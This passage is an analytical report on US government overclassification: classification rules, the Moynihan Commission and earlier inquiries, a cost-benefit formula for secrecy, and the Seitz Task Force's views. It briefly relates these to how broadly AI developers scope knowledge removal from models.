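# Overclassification and the Costs of Secrecy to Science and Security

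## How information is classified and what overclassification means

Since the 1950s, official inquiries and scientists have argued that the United States government keeps too much information secret. They say the excess slows research, shields secret work from criticism and weakens the protection of the most important secrets. How good is the evidence for these claims? Does it bear on the newer decision of whether developers who remove dangerous knowledge from AI models should take out a wide field or a narrow one?

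Classification is the formal marking of government information as secret, with legal limits on who may see it. Most of the rules come from the president. Every president since Franklin Roosevelt has worked under executive orders on the subject, and Congress has legislated mainly on nuclear information. Barack Obama signed the current order, Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009). It was still in force in August 2025, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system from within the National Archives, sent the president its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

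### The damage test and the three levels

Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The government must own, produce or control the information. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The official must also judge that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage.

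The fourth condition is the damage test, which determines the level of classification. Information is Confidential if disclosure would do "damage", Secret if it would do "serious damage", and Top Secret if it would do "exceptionally grave damage". The order gives no scale for these words, and officials most often choose Secret, the middle level. The Moynihan Commission, which Congress set up to study government secrecy, reported in *Rethinking Classification* (1997) that 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on these matters, wrote in *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) that estimating the damage is often "an exercise in speculation".

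Several provisions favor openness. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it open, and one who doubts the level must choose the lower. Nobody may classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. Basic scientific research stays open unless it is "clearly related to the national security", a phrase that leaves officials some discretion. Quist (1993) explains in *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of a handbook for classifiers, that in practice officials generally classify basic research only after a breakthrough with a direct security use, or when a result radically changes an existing field. The rule on doubt, however, gives outsiders no right that a court would enforce, so it depends on compliance by the officials it is meant to restrain.

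### Original and derivative classification

Original classification is the initial decision by a designated official that a piece of information is secret. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, Goitein and Shapiro (2011) counted 2,378 such officials in fiscal year 2010, down from more than 13,000 at one time.

Most classification is derivative, meaning that someone marks a new document as classified because it repeats classified information or falls under a classification guide. A guide lists the details of a subject that must stay secret, with a level and a duration for each. People who classify derivatively need no classification authority of their own, and they must follow the original decision. If an official decides that the top speed of a new missile is Secret, an engineer who mentions the speed in a memo must mark that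 passage Secret, and so must a budget analyst who copies the engineer's sentence into a spreadsheet. If the analyst draws on several classified sources, the new document takes the latest declassification date among them.

One original decision can therefore lead to many derivative ones. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the last government-wide counts, for 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original. The ratio is rough, because the agencies' figures were so poor that the oversight office stopped publishing them. But even with a large error, nearly all classification decisions would still be based on guides and source documents.

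Much therefore depends on how well officials write classification guides. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nine guides line by line from the Departments of Commerce and State and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research. It found eight of them deficient in at least one required element. Three either lacked specific reasons for classification or left the classification decision to the user. Nine guides are too few to represent the whole government, but a vague guide encourages the cautious over-marking that critics describe, because an employee in doubt has no clear instructions to follow.

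Officials may also classify a compilation of facts that are individually open, provided the combination reveals something new that itself meets the standard.

### Limits on access, and the separate law for nuclear information

To read a classified file, a person needs a high enough security clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that they require the specific information to do authorized government work. The Moynihan Commission noted that people inside the system had argued for decades over how well the need-to-know rule was followed, and that computer networks were making it harder to enforce. Agencies responded by adding further restrictions, such as the ORCON marking, which forbids passing a document on without its originator's approval.

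Special access programs have the strongest protection, with safeguards beyond the normal ones for a given classification level. Only a handful of senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary rules would not protect it. Under the order, they must also keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum". In principle, then, the system can already identify its core secrets, those whose loss would do the gravest damage to national security, and guard them more closely than the rest.

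A different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear information. It creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits this description is classified from the moment it exists, without a decision by any official, which is why people call it "born classified". Energy Department officials told the Moynihan Commission that the Act was the basis for 80 to 90 percent of the department's classification decisions.

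Officials consider harm from Restricted Data only when they decide whether to release it. They must then ask whether publication would bring "undue risk to the common defense and security". The executive order requires officials to have a reason to classify information, but the Act reverses the burden of proof by requiring a reason to release it.

### Two senses of overclassification

Overclassification can mean two things, and arguments about it often go wrong because people have different meanings in mind. The first is classifying information that does not meet the legal standard. Goitein and Shapiro, who equate the word with "needless classification", give the example of a 2006 cable in which an American diplomat described a wedding in Dagestan, a republic in southern Russia. The paragraph on what happens at a typical Dagestani wedding was marked Confidential, though no one could plausibly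 describe the damage that disclosing it would cause. Errors of this kind violate the order, and better training or supervision could in principle eliminate them.

In the second sense, information is overclassified when it meets the legal standard but keeping it secret does more harm than it prevents. This can happen even when officials follow the order, because they must identify the damage that disclosure could cause but need not weigh it against the harm of secrecy. The order provides for such weighing only in its rules on declassification. Under those rules, information that still meets the standard is presumed to need protection, but "in some exceptional cases" the public interest in disclosure may outweigh that need, a judgement left to a senior official's discretion.

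Official reviews can miss the second sense of overclassification for the same reason. A March 2025 presidential order had agencies review whether their policies led them to classify material "beyond what is necessary to protect critical national security interests", in the words of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (2025) reply. This necessity test is stricter than the damage test, but it also leaves out the harm that secrecy does.

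Quist, writing under an earlier order with a similar damage test, divided the decision into three steps: whether disclosure could do damage, whether it is reasonable to expect that damage, and whether the damage exceeds the benefit to the nation of having the information open. The order omitted the third step, which Quist treated as a gap in the rules. He held that classifiers generally took this step anyway, and his handbook, *Security Classification of Information*, adds that such balancing had always been part of decisions to declassify atomic energy information. Four years later, the Moynihan Commission concluded that classifiers did not give the costs of secrecy equal weight. Neither Quist nor the Commission offers a measurement, but the Commission's view fits the incentives better, since an official who releases something harmful may face sanctions, while the costs of needless secrecy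 fall on other people.

### The balance as a formula

Martin Libicki and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, set four conditions for secrecy in *What Should Be Classified?* (2010), which the Federation of American Scientists summarized. Classification must make the adversary less likely to get the information, the information must change what the adversary knows, the new knowledge must affect a decision, and the decision must hurt the United States. Even then, classification is justified only if its costs don't exceed its benefits. When they applied this test to a set of military data-sharing protocols that the Joint Staff had asked about, they found no good reason to classify the protocols as a whole, though some related data might need protection.

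Their reasoning fits into one line:

benefit of secrecy = (p1 − p0) × H

Here p1 is the chance that an adversary gains the information if it is open, p0 is the chance if it is secret, and H is the harm if the adversary has it. RAND's first condition concerns the difference between the two chances, and the other three concern H. The cost of secrecy, C, is research that others could not do, review that outsiders could not give, and the expense of handling (safes, guards, clearances). An item is overclassified in the second sense when it passes the damage test and C exceeds the benefit.

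Both chances usually lie between 0 and 1. An adversary may overlook an open fact, so p1 can be well below 1. Spies, leaks and independent discovery, in which an outsider finds the secret fact through their own research, all raise p0. Both chances must refer to a stated period, say five years, because much of the benefit of secrecy is delay. Quist lists lead time, the interval in which the United States can develop a weapon before a rival does, among the main reasons to classify a technical advance.

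Suppose that in an invented case p1 = 0.5 and p0 = 0.4, while H = 100 and C = 15 in the same arbitrary units of value. An official who applies the damage test sees a harm of 100 from disclosure and classifies the item, which is correct under the order. But secrecy lowers the adversary's chance by only 10 percentage points, so it is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, less than the 15 the country gives up. With these values of H and C, secrecy would have to lower the adversary's chance by more than 15 percentage points to be worthwhile.

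| Illustrative item | H | p1 | p0 | C | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact (first sense) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| The case above (second sense) | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| Same fact, better guarded | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 40 | +25 |
| Core secret, guarded no better | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15 | 100 | +85 |

The third row shows that whether an item is overclassified depends partly on how well the system keeps secrets, so the same fact can be worth classifying in a tight program but not in a leaky one. It also depends on the date. As rival laboratories approach a discovery, p0 climbs toward p1 and the benefit shrinks, while the costs may stay the same. An item that an official was right to classify can thus become overclassified a few years later. The order handles this crudely, by having officials set a declassification date in advance,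 normally no more than ten years ahead, and up to 25 for more sensitive information.

The formula covers one item at a time, so it leaves out dilution, the weakening of protection for core secrets that is said to follow from protecting too much else. If dilution is real, marking one more document slightly raises p0 for every other secret. Raising it by 0.001 for a secret with H = 10,000 would add 10 to the expected harm, as much as the whole benefit in the worked case. Whether dilution happens is an empirical question that the formula cannot settle.

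Defenders of the damage test can fairly object that nobody knows the size of either the harm from disclosure or the cost of secrecy. This is a serious difficulty when the harm might be enormous and the cost is spread thinly over people who never learn what they missed. But the damage test also depends on a guess at the harm, and ignoring the cost amounts to guessing that it is zero. Herbert Lin, in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security*, suggests attaching a cost metric to classified documents to give agencies an economic reason to classify less.

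### Removing knowledge from an AI model

Knowledge removal means making an AI model lack certain knowledge, usually because the developer fears that someone could use the model to do harm, such as building a biological weapon. A language model gets its knowledge from the text it is trained on, so developers can act before or after training. With data filtering, they leave selected material out of the training data, though the model may still piece some of it together from what remains. With unlearning, they adjust a trained model's internal parameters until it loses the selected knowledge, while trying to disturb the rest as little as possible. Both methods require choosing a removal target, the body of knowledge to be removed. The target might be as narrow as the laboratory steps that make one dangerous virus spread more easily, or as broad as the whole of virology. A broader target is harder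 to get around, but it is likely to cause more collateral loss, the loss of harmless knowledge or abilities, such as the ability to help a student understand how a vaccine works.

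## The Moynihan Commission of 1997 and earlier official inquiries

The Moynihan Commission's 1997 report is the best-known official statement that the United States classifies too much, though its main claims were already about forty years old.

### Earlier inquiries, 1956 to 1994

In August 1956 the Secretary of Defense asked Charles Coolidge and four retired officers, an admiral and three generals, to examine how his department handled secrets. Their Committee on Classified Information (1956) spoke with about fifty people and reported within three months. It found that overclassification had reached "serious proportions" and blamed this partly on incentives, since officers could expect severe criticism from their seniors for letting sensitive information out but rarely heard a complaint for protecting too much.

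The committee also made an early version of the dilution argument. Drawing on interviews, it judged that the system was so overloaded that it protected the information that needed protection less well, and that the mass of classified paper had made many people in the department casual about it. The committee conceded that nobody could determine how serious unauthorized disclosures were, because officials can assess only the ones that come to light. It therefore could not check whether real secrets leaked more often as the volume of classified paper grew.

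The members thought the rules were sound and mainly proposed better discipline in applying them. They wanted superiors to send back overclassified papers and the services to stop classifying things that nobody could hide, such as the shape of a test aircraft that had to roll out of a factory beside a public highway. They were just as worried about leaks, and for the most serious ones they proposed summoning the journalist before a grand jury to find the source.

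Congress had meanwhile created the Commission on Government Security in 1955, under Loyd Wright, a former president of the American Bar Association. It reported in 1957 on subjects from atomic energy to passports. In *Chairman's Foreword*, his introduction to the 1997 report, Moynihan quotes the Wright Commission's warning about "overclassification of information which retards scientific and technological progress" and so deprives the country of the lead time that free exchange brings. Yet the commission also proposed two new laws, one to punish anyone, inside the government or out, who knowingly disclosed classified information, and another to let courts hear some wiretap evidence of subversion. Moynihan remarks that nobody seriously considered its proposals.

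The Joint Security Commission studied security across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies after the Cold War. It wrote in *Classification Management* (1994) that the classification system had "grown out of control" and that insiders trusted it no more than outsiders did. Agencies had added at least nine categories of protection to the three classification levels, and managers of special access programs could each set their own security rules. Two military services and the Energy Department were working on the same technological application under three different sets of rules, ranging from ordinary Secret to a Top Secret special access program whose protection included deadly force. One general compared the approach to guarding every blade of grass on a baseball field, which would take a hundred players, when four could protect home plate.

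The Joint Security Commission proposed a single level of classification with two degrees of protection. It named nine kinds of information that might deserve the higher degree, among them human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction. President Clinton's 1995 order nevertheless kept the three existing levels. An early draft had dropped the Confidential level, but the armed services would have had to replace many of their safes to store Confidential papers as Secret, and officials feared the change could undermine past and pending prosecutions under the Espionage Act.

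### The Commission's mandate, members and evidence

Congress set up the Moynihan Commission in the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal years 1994 and 1995. It was only the second statutory inquiry into government secrecy, after the Wright Commission. Moynihan cited remarks Senator John Kerry made to colleagues in 1993 as an example of what led to the Commission. Kerry said that few of the classified pages he had seen in an inquiry into missing servicemen had any current importance, and that officials had often kept documents secret to hide embarrassing political information.

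The president appointed four of the Moynihan Commission's twelve members, and the party leaders in the Senate and House appointed two each (*Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy*, 1997). Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, chaired the commission, and Representative Larry Combest, a Texas Republican, was vice chairman. The other members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms, the political scientist Samuel Huntington, John Podesta, and John Deutch, who had just left as Director of Central Intelligence. The commission sent the president its unanimous report on March 3, 1997.

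The Moynihan Commission's members and staff held hearings, interviewed officials, visited agencies and looked at classified documents. They also sent a questionnaire to all 13 cabinet departments and to 34 agencies that seemed likely to hold sensitive unclassified information. The 12 departments and 32 agencies that answered used at least 52 different protective markings on unclassified material, such as "For Official Use Only". The commission found that these markings, though separate from classification, affect it. Officials worried that other agencies would not protect papers carrying such labels, and some admitted that they improperly classified information to make sure it was protected.

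In September 1996, Moynihan Commission staff reviewed about 100 classified documents at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to *Overview*, the first chapter of the Commission's report, nearly every intelligence report they saw still carried a marking that let the originating agency decide the date of declassification, which President Clinton had abolished well over a year before. The NSA had put off changing its software because it expected further changes in policy and wanted to update the software for all of them at once. The Commission used the review as evidence that frequent rule changes are costly and slow to take effect. It did not use the documents to estimate how many deserved to be secret.

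### How the Commission explained overclassification

Classifiers were supposed to decide first whether information fell into an eligible category and then whether its disclosure could do damage, but the Moynihan Commission found that they often skipped the second step. Ronald Reagan's order had encouraged this for more than a decade by directing that eligible information "shall be classified". Clinton changed the wording to "may", but the practice continued. For example, because weapons systems are an eligible category, officials had also classified logistical and administrative details about the weapons, although it was doubtful that disclosing them could do any damage.

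A broad reading of the National Security Act of 1947 made overclassification worse. The Act charged the Director of Central Intelligence with protecting "sources and methods", but neither the Act nor any executive order defined the phrase. Agencies sometimes stretched it to cover what they learned from newspapers, books and broadcasts, on the theory that even a choice of reading reveals how analysts work. In some fields, such as economic analysis, these open sources supplied up to 95 percent of the information the agencies collected.

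An initial classification error then spreads through derivative classification, which relies on older documents and classification guides. From 1990 to 1995, 94 percent of classification actions were derivative. Agencies had cut the number of original classifiers from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995, but those officials made only the remaining 6 percent of decisions. There were thousands of guides, many of them hundreds of pages long and many classified. Some contradicted one another, and contractors complained that others did not account for facts already in the public domain.

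The 94 percent figure alone does not show that anyone classified too much, because a derivative marking is correct if the original decision was correct and the person copying it reads the guide properly. It does suggest that a reform aimed at the few thousand original classifiers will change little unless it also improves the guides.

An estimated three million people, about two million in the government and armed forces and one million in industry, could mark information as classified. Nearly anyone with a clearance could do it, from a new soldier to a contractor's employee. The government required no training for them, and many did not know that they were classifying information. In his foreword, Moynihan counted 21,871 original and 374,244 derivative Top Secret markings for 1995. He asked whether there could really have been some 400,000 new secrets in one year whose disclosure would do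 exceptionally grave damage. But derivative markings mostly repeat existing secrets, so the original markings are a better count of new Top Secret decisions. There were about 22,000 of them, which is still more than 400 a week.

The Commission also objected that officials considered only damage when deciding what to classify. It wanted them to weigh the information's vulnerability, the likelihood of its loss, its value to an adversary and the cost of protecting it. These factors correspond closely to the terms of the formula in the previous section. Vulnerability affects the chance that an adversary learns the information anyway, value to an adversary affects the harm, and the expense of protection is part of the cost. The Commission did not combine the factors, and it warned against turning them into "complicated mathematical formulas". It believed that "simply having to think more" would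 lead to better decisions.

The Commission had a little evidence that making officials pause to consider each decision would reduce classification. The National Security Council had added a screen to its email system that kept staff from sending or printing a message until they certified whether it needed classification, and a former official told the Commission that this had contributed to a recent drop in classification there. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department already required a written justification for each original classification decision and reported no serious burden. But one official's recollection of one office can't show how much such a pause would change in agencies with a million employees.

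Few classifiers had to answer for what they did. Clinton's order made original classifiers give a reason, but they could satisfy the rule by citing a category. Most agencies did not require derivative classifiers to put their names on what they marked, so nobody could trace a bad marking to its author. The Information Security Oversight Office, whose director described the job as "overseeing agency oversight", made no on-site review of any agency's classified documents between 1994 and late 1996. It had issued only one formal report on an abuse of classification, and it had no authority over nuclear Restricted Data.

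The Commission drew its examples from documents and meetings it encountered itself. One intelligence agency sent its employees a memo about a "family day", when relatives could visit, and marked it Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover. Without the name, the memo would have needed no classification. Officials at an intelligence agency classified the whole agenda of a meeting with the Commission because one word, which was not crucial to the topic, revealed a classified relationship. When Commission staff asked why some briefing slides were classified, they heard answers such as "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

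These cases suggest a narrower problem than the Commission's general account does. An undercover officer's name is a proper secret, and so, perhaps, was the relationship that the word in the agenda revealed. In both cases the official unnecessarily put the secret into a document that had to circulate. Better drafting, rather than a stricter test for secrecy, would solve that problem. The answer about the slides is a much better example of classification by habit. The Commission does not say how many documents its staff examined to find these cases, so the cases show that such errors happened but not how common they were.

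### Less secrecy for better protection

This diagnosis led the commission to the conclusion that made its report well known. It wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, "Secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall." The commission quoted Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 that when everything is classified, nothing is.

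The Moynihan Commission gave two main reasons for classifying less information. First, guards, safes and background checks cost money, so an agency that protects less can spend more on each thing it protects. The second reason was respect for the rules. The members thought it had become almost routine for loyal officials to leak classified information in policy disputes. They argued that leaks make it harder to tell which secrets matter, which weakens the rules protecting the most important information.

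Both reasons are plausible, but they apply to some losses more than others. A person who thinks most secrets are trivial may well talk to a reporter. It is less clear that having fewer classified documents would have stopped Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the identities of American agents to Moscow. The Commission found that the main danger came from trusted insiders who decide to spy later in their careers. Classifying less might still help by reducing the number of people who need clearances, a separate mechanism from respect for the rules, but the size of that effect is unknown.

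The Commission wanted to keep secret the identities of sources whose lives would be in danger if they were exposed, intelligence methods whose loss would cripple collection, and information that could help terrorists, and it called for "zero tolerance" of leaks of such material. The first chapter adds military plans, diplomatic negotiations and the government's internal debates. Most of its examples of successful secrecy are old, such as the codebreaking of the Second World War, Lockheed's secret aircraft projects from the 1950s on, and the diplomacy before Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972. The Commission explained that most recent wartime successes were still classified. This makes it harder to weigh the benefits and harms of secrecy, because the public can see many needless secrets and few of the useful ones.

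To carry out their conclusion, the members proposed a statute of six short sections:

1. Officials may classify information only if there is a demonstrable need to protect it for national security, and they must keep classification to a minimum.
2. The president sets the procedures, publishes them for public comment, and gives declassification resources as a program parallel to classification.
3. The standards must weigh the benefit of public disclosure against the need for protection, and information stays open if there is significant doubt.
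4. Information stays secret for at most ten years unless the agency recertifies it on a current assessment of risk, and for at most 30 years unless release would demonstrably harm a person or an ongoing government activity.
5. Nothing in the law allows an agency to withhold information from Congress.
6. A National Declassification Center coordinates and oversees declassification across the government.

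The third section would have changed classification decisions the most. It would have legally required officials to weigh the benefits of secrecy against its harms, which the damage test leaves out. The first section would have required a need for secrecy, whereas the executive order requires only a possibility of damage.

The Moynihan Commission favored a statute, even though the president could order most of its proposed changes alone, and pointed to the record of executive orders. Presidents had issued six since 1951, and with one exception a new order had followed each time the White House changed parties. Some officials who disliked an order waited for the next one. Agencies had not fully carried out Jimmy Carter's declassification rules when Ronald Reagan cut them back. Officials from several agencies told the Commission that they would be more likely to follow rules that had the force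 of law.

The legal objection to Congress legislating on secrecy is that the power to classify belongs to the president. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that this power flows primarily from the president's role as commander in chief. The Commission answered that Congress has its own constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces, and that secrecy may fall within what Justice Robert Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the president and Congress may both have authority. Congress had already legislated on secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act and in the 1992 law on records of the Kennedy assassination, and the Commission found that neither law had kept agencies from protecting sensitive information.

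### How much the report can prove

The Moynihan Commission's central conclusion, that classifying less information improves protection of the rest, came partly from Congress. The Commission quotes the law that created it as calling for proposals to cut the amount of classified information "and thereby to strengthen the protection" of whatever officials rightly classify. The members could have rejected that assumption, and the agreement of a former intelligence director and a senator as conservative as Helms is some evidence in its favor. But their agreement reflects experienced opinion, and the Commission did not compare agencies or periods with more and less classification to see which lost fewer secrets.

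The Moynihan Commission had material for comparing the amount of classification with the safety of core secrets. It reported that the number of classification actions in the mid-1990s was the lowest since counting began in 1979. If overclassification diluted the protection of core secrets, and cutting back helped quickly, those secrets should have been getting safer. But the Commission reported that many insiders still thought the system failed to protect them. This doesn't refute the dilution theory, because the stock of old classified paper was still enormous and a fall in new markings might take years to matter. It does show that the theory was only loosely tied to anything officials had measured.

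Since 1995, intelligence agencies had moved an estimated 95 percent of the imagery from one class of satellite system out of a tightly restricted compartment and down to the Secret level. The Commission described this as a gain for military users, few of whom had clearances above Secret. It did not examine whether foreign governments learned more about the satellites afterward.

The report is even weaker on science. The Commission left out patent secrecy, trade secrets and export controls except where they bore directly on protecting government secrets. These are the rules through which secrecy most directly affects inventors and companies outside the government. The report's first chapter relied on the Seitz Task Force, a Pentagon panel of scientists that had reported in 1970, for the claim that classification slows research. The Commission endorsed that earlier judgment but added little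 evidence of its own.

The Moynihan Commission cited estimates of needless classification ranging from a few percent to 90 percent, and concluded that attempts to quantify the excess precisely "may be futile" and would do little to explain causes or remedies. Yet it strongly endorsed efforts to count what security costs in dollars, and it asked classifiers to weigh costs against benefits every day. These positions are compatible, since a person can make a sensible comparison without a precise number. But without any measure of how much was overclassified, Congress would have had no way to tell whether the proposed statute had worked.

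Moynihan's argument about secrecy and judgment has a similar gap. In the spring of 1960 the social scientist Lloyd Free surveyed a thousand Cubans and found that they were unlikely to abandon Fidel Castro. His report was public, and government agencies received it. A year later the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which depended on a popular revolt that never came. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention had the survey been classified, because people in a culture of secrecy discount public information. The damage test cannot account for such a cost. But Moynihan was guessing at what officials would have done, and they had other reasons to ignore a discouraging poll.

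### Objections from the vice chairman and from an outside critic

In the *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, Combest agreed that the government classified too much information and kept it secret too long, and he called the recommendations basically sound. But he thought the report might lean too far toward openness, and wrote that if the system had to err, "it should err on the side of secrecy". He also thought that the goals of protecting and reducing secrecy were divergent and in some respects conflicting, and that they fit together less neatly than the Commission's mandate implied.

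His most specific argument was against releasing old records in bulk. A foreign intelligence service that reads thousands of documents together can see patterns that no single document reveals, such as what American agencies wanted to know and how they went about learning it. It might identify a source that way, and informants who feared exposure would then stop talking. He preferred to release documents on subjects of public or historical interest, so that trained specialists would not have to leave more urgent work to clear everything by a deadline. He gave no case in which bulk release had exposed a source, and his argument applies more to old files than to the decision to classify new ones. Still, the harm he described grows with the volume of records released, just as the harm from dilution is supposed to grow with the volume of records kept secret.

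Combest also expected trouble with a statute, which Congress might water down until it created only the illusion of reform. Two months later, in *Statement by Vice Chairman Larry Combest* (Combest, 1997), he told a Senate committee that the recommendations struck "a proper balance", so his doubts never amounted to a dissent.

In *Summer 1997 Update* (1997), Steven Aftergood, who followed secrecy policy for the Federation of American Scientists, called the Commission's report impressive and often eloquent. He thought the Government Secrecy Act of 1997, which members of the Commission had introduced, might become the basis for real reform, but he warned that Congress had been resisting the Clinton administration's efforts at openness.

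Two years later, Aftergood (1999) was more doubtful about a secrecy law. In *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review of Moynihan's book on the history of secrecy, he noted that the executive branch had started most of the recent progress. Clinton's 1995 order had led to the declassification of 400 million pages in two years, roughly a fifth of the backlog, and the Energy Department had opened some 70 categories of nuclear information. Congress had meanwhile refused to disclose the total intelligence budget and suspended the automatic declassification program for several months. He argued that such a Congress might use a secrecy law to promote secrecy. A legal duty also did not guarantee results, since hundreds of millions of pages of nuclear records had piled up even though the Atomic Energy Act had long required their continuous review.

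Aftergood thought that outside groups would probably lead any move to a culture of openness by suing agencies or threatening to, as one group had over the CIA's internal report on the Bay of Pigs. His review strongly criticizes the Commission's remedy but does not undermine its diagnosis. However, his argument is based on the politics of a few years. The next president could replace the 1995 order he praised, which is why the Commission wanted a law.

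### What became of the recommendations

Congress never passed the statute. Nearly twenty years after the report, Thomas Blanton told a House committee that most of its recommendations had never been carried out (*Testimony of Thomas Blanton*, 2016). Blanton had testified before the Commission and directed the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents. The Director of Central Intelligence had not issued the proposed directive limiting the use of "sources and methods" as a reason for secrecy.

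Barack Obama's 2009 order did create the National Declassification Center, but the center has little power over the agencies. Blanton described a process in which a single classified word could hold up a whole document and send it back for another review years later. He partly blamed the Commission, which had promised that the center would not override agencies' control of their own records. He thought it made this promise to satisfy Deutch, who ran the CIA during most of its work.

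Other ideas entered the rules without a statute. As the Commission had urged, Obama's order requires derivative classifiers to identify themselves on what they mark and to take training at least every two years, with emphasis on avoiding overclassification. Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000 but gave it only the power to advise. For the most part, the government accepted changes in procedure and refused those that would have taken decisions away from agencies or made officials weigh the public benefit of openness before classifying.

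Complaints continued after these changes. In an annual report summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2018), the government's own oversight office called the classification system unsustainable. The office told the president that overclassification was hindering the sharing of information needed to respond to threats.

Legislators tried again in 2024 with the bipartisan Classification Reform for Transparency Act. Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote in September 2026 that Congress should build on that bill and take up the Moynihan proposal. She proposes an interagency task force to define "damage to the national security" strictly, financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and rewards for employees who successfully challenge a classification. She would also make each agency spend an amount equal to 10 percent of its classification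 costs on declassification. Her penalties and rewards address a problem the Coolidge committee described in 1956, that officials risked more by classifying too little than too much.

Besides the review the president ordered in March 2025, the President's Management Agenda, the White House's plan for running the government, now lists overclassification as an area for reform, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB CY2025 Report to Congress* (2026), dated May 28, says the board worked mainly on options for structural reform and on using artificial intelligence to speed up declassification in 2025.

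The president still makes most of the rules on secrecy, as in 1997, and can loosen them as abruptly as tighten them. In July 2026 President Trump said that his appointee Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A former official warned that careless releases could expose hacking tools, damage relations with other governments and get people killed. The Commission's draft statute would have done little to prevent such releases, because it limited how long information could stay secret but set no minimum period of protection.

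## What scientists with access to secret work reported

The Moynihan Commission's claim that classification slows research came from a panel of scientists with first-hand knowledge of secret weapons work. The Defense Science Board (1970), a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, set up the panel, called the Task Force on Secrecy, in late 1969 under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its nine members included Edward Teller, who had worked on the atomic and hydrogen bombs. The panel consulted others, including the physicists Luis Alvarez and Eugene Wigner and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. In July 1970 Seitz told the board that the Pentagon's classification system needed "major surgery".

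### How long the Seitz Task Force expected secrets to last

The Pentagon's research office, which had requested the study, asked how long classified information could stay unknown to potential enemies. The members guessed (their word) that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but they warned against relying on the secrecy of vital information for more than one year. Elsewhere in the report they were more pessimistic, and thought classified information in general was unlikely to stay secret for five years. They did not show how they reached either figure.

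They gave two reasons why secrets do not last long. First, a reasonably sophisticated group can independently work out many kinds of technical information once it decides the effort is worthwhile. The members noted that secrecy had not long delayed the British or Chinese hydrogen bombs. Second, they thought a determined adversary could usually get through the defenses of an open society by espionage, as the Soviet Union had during the war. They believed secrecy worked much better against "restrained friends" and incompetents, neither of whom they considered a serious threat.

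The benefit of secrecy depends on the difference between p1 and p0 in the first section's formula. If the members were right, that difference shrinks almost to zero within a year or so for the information that adversaries want most.

The members also claimed that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, such as the discovery that an atomic bomb can work. That example is poor, because the United States itself revealed this by using the bomb. Outsiders cannot check the general claim, since they would not know about an important discovery that was still secret. The claim carries somewhat more weight coming from people who had worked inside secret programs and might have known of exceptions.

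### What the members thought secrecy did to research

The task force believed that classifying technical information could do more harm than good "by stifling critical discussion and review". When only a few people can see a result, there are fewer chances to find mistakes in it or suggest a better approach. The members pointed to microwave electronics, computers, nuclear reactors and transistors as fields that had done better because their research was open.

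The scientists were especially worried about special access programs. They examined one, Eighth Card, and concluded that the Pentagon should never have put it under special access. During the Second World War, most of the best American scientists worked full-time on secret research, so even a closed program could draw on varied talent. By 1970, many of the most capable people had only a loose connection with military work, or none, so closed programs lost their help.

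Laboratories that did highly classified work were also finding it harder to hire the best scientists. The members blamed this partly on isolation, and thought quality suffered when scientists were less accountable to their peers. One member predicted that if the trend continued for another decade, American weapons research would become "little better than mediocre". The Vietnam War could also explain the hiring difficulty, because it had made military research unpopular at many universities by 1970. The members did not try to separate its effect from that of secrecy.

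### The 90 percent estimate

The task force's members believed that the Pentagon could profitably reduce the volume of classified scientific and technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent" if it classified less and for shorter periods. At the time, a large share of Top Secret technical information took twelve years to become public, dropping to Secret after three years and to Confidential after six. The task force wanted officials to limit each document's classification, generally to between one and five years, and to extend it only on clear evidence.

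If time limits cut the average period of secrecy from twelve years to three, the stock of classified documents would eventually shrink by three-quarters, even if officials classified as many new ones each year as before. If they also classified 60 percent fewer new documents, the stock would fall to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 of its old size, a 90 percent cut. The task force did not publish such a calculation and offered its 90 percent figure only as an opinion. But the example shows that a person could accept the figure without believing that nine in ten classified documents had never deserved protection.

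The members argued that if only a tenth as much information were classified, officials could think harder about each decision and enforce the rules more strictly. The Coolidge committee had made the same dilution argument in 1956, and the evidence for it had not improved much since. The members cited frequent leaks to the press as a sign that people had little respect for the rules, but they did not show that leaks were rarer where there was less to protect.

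### Where the task force drew the line

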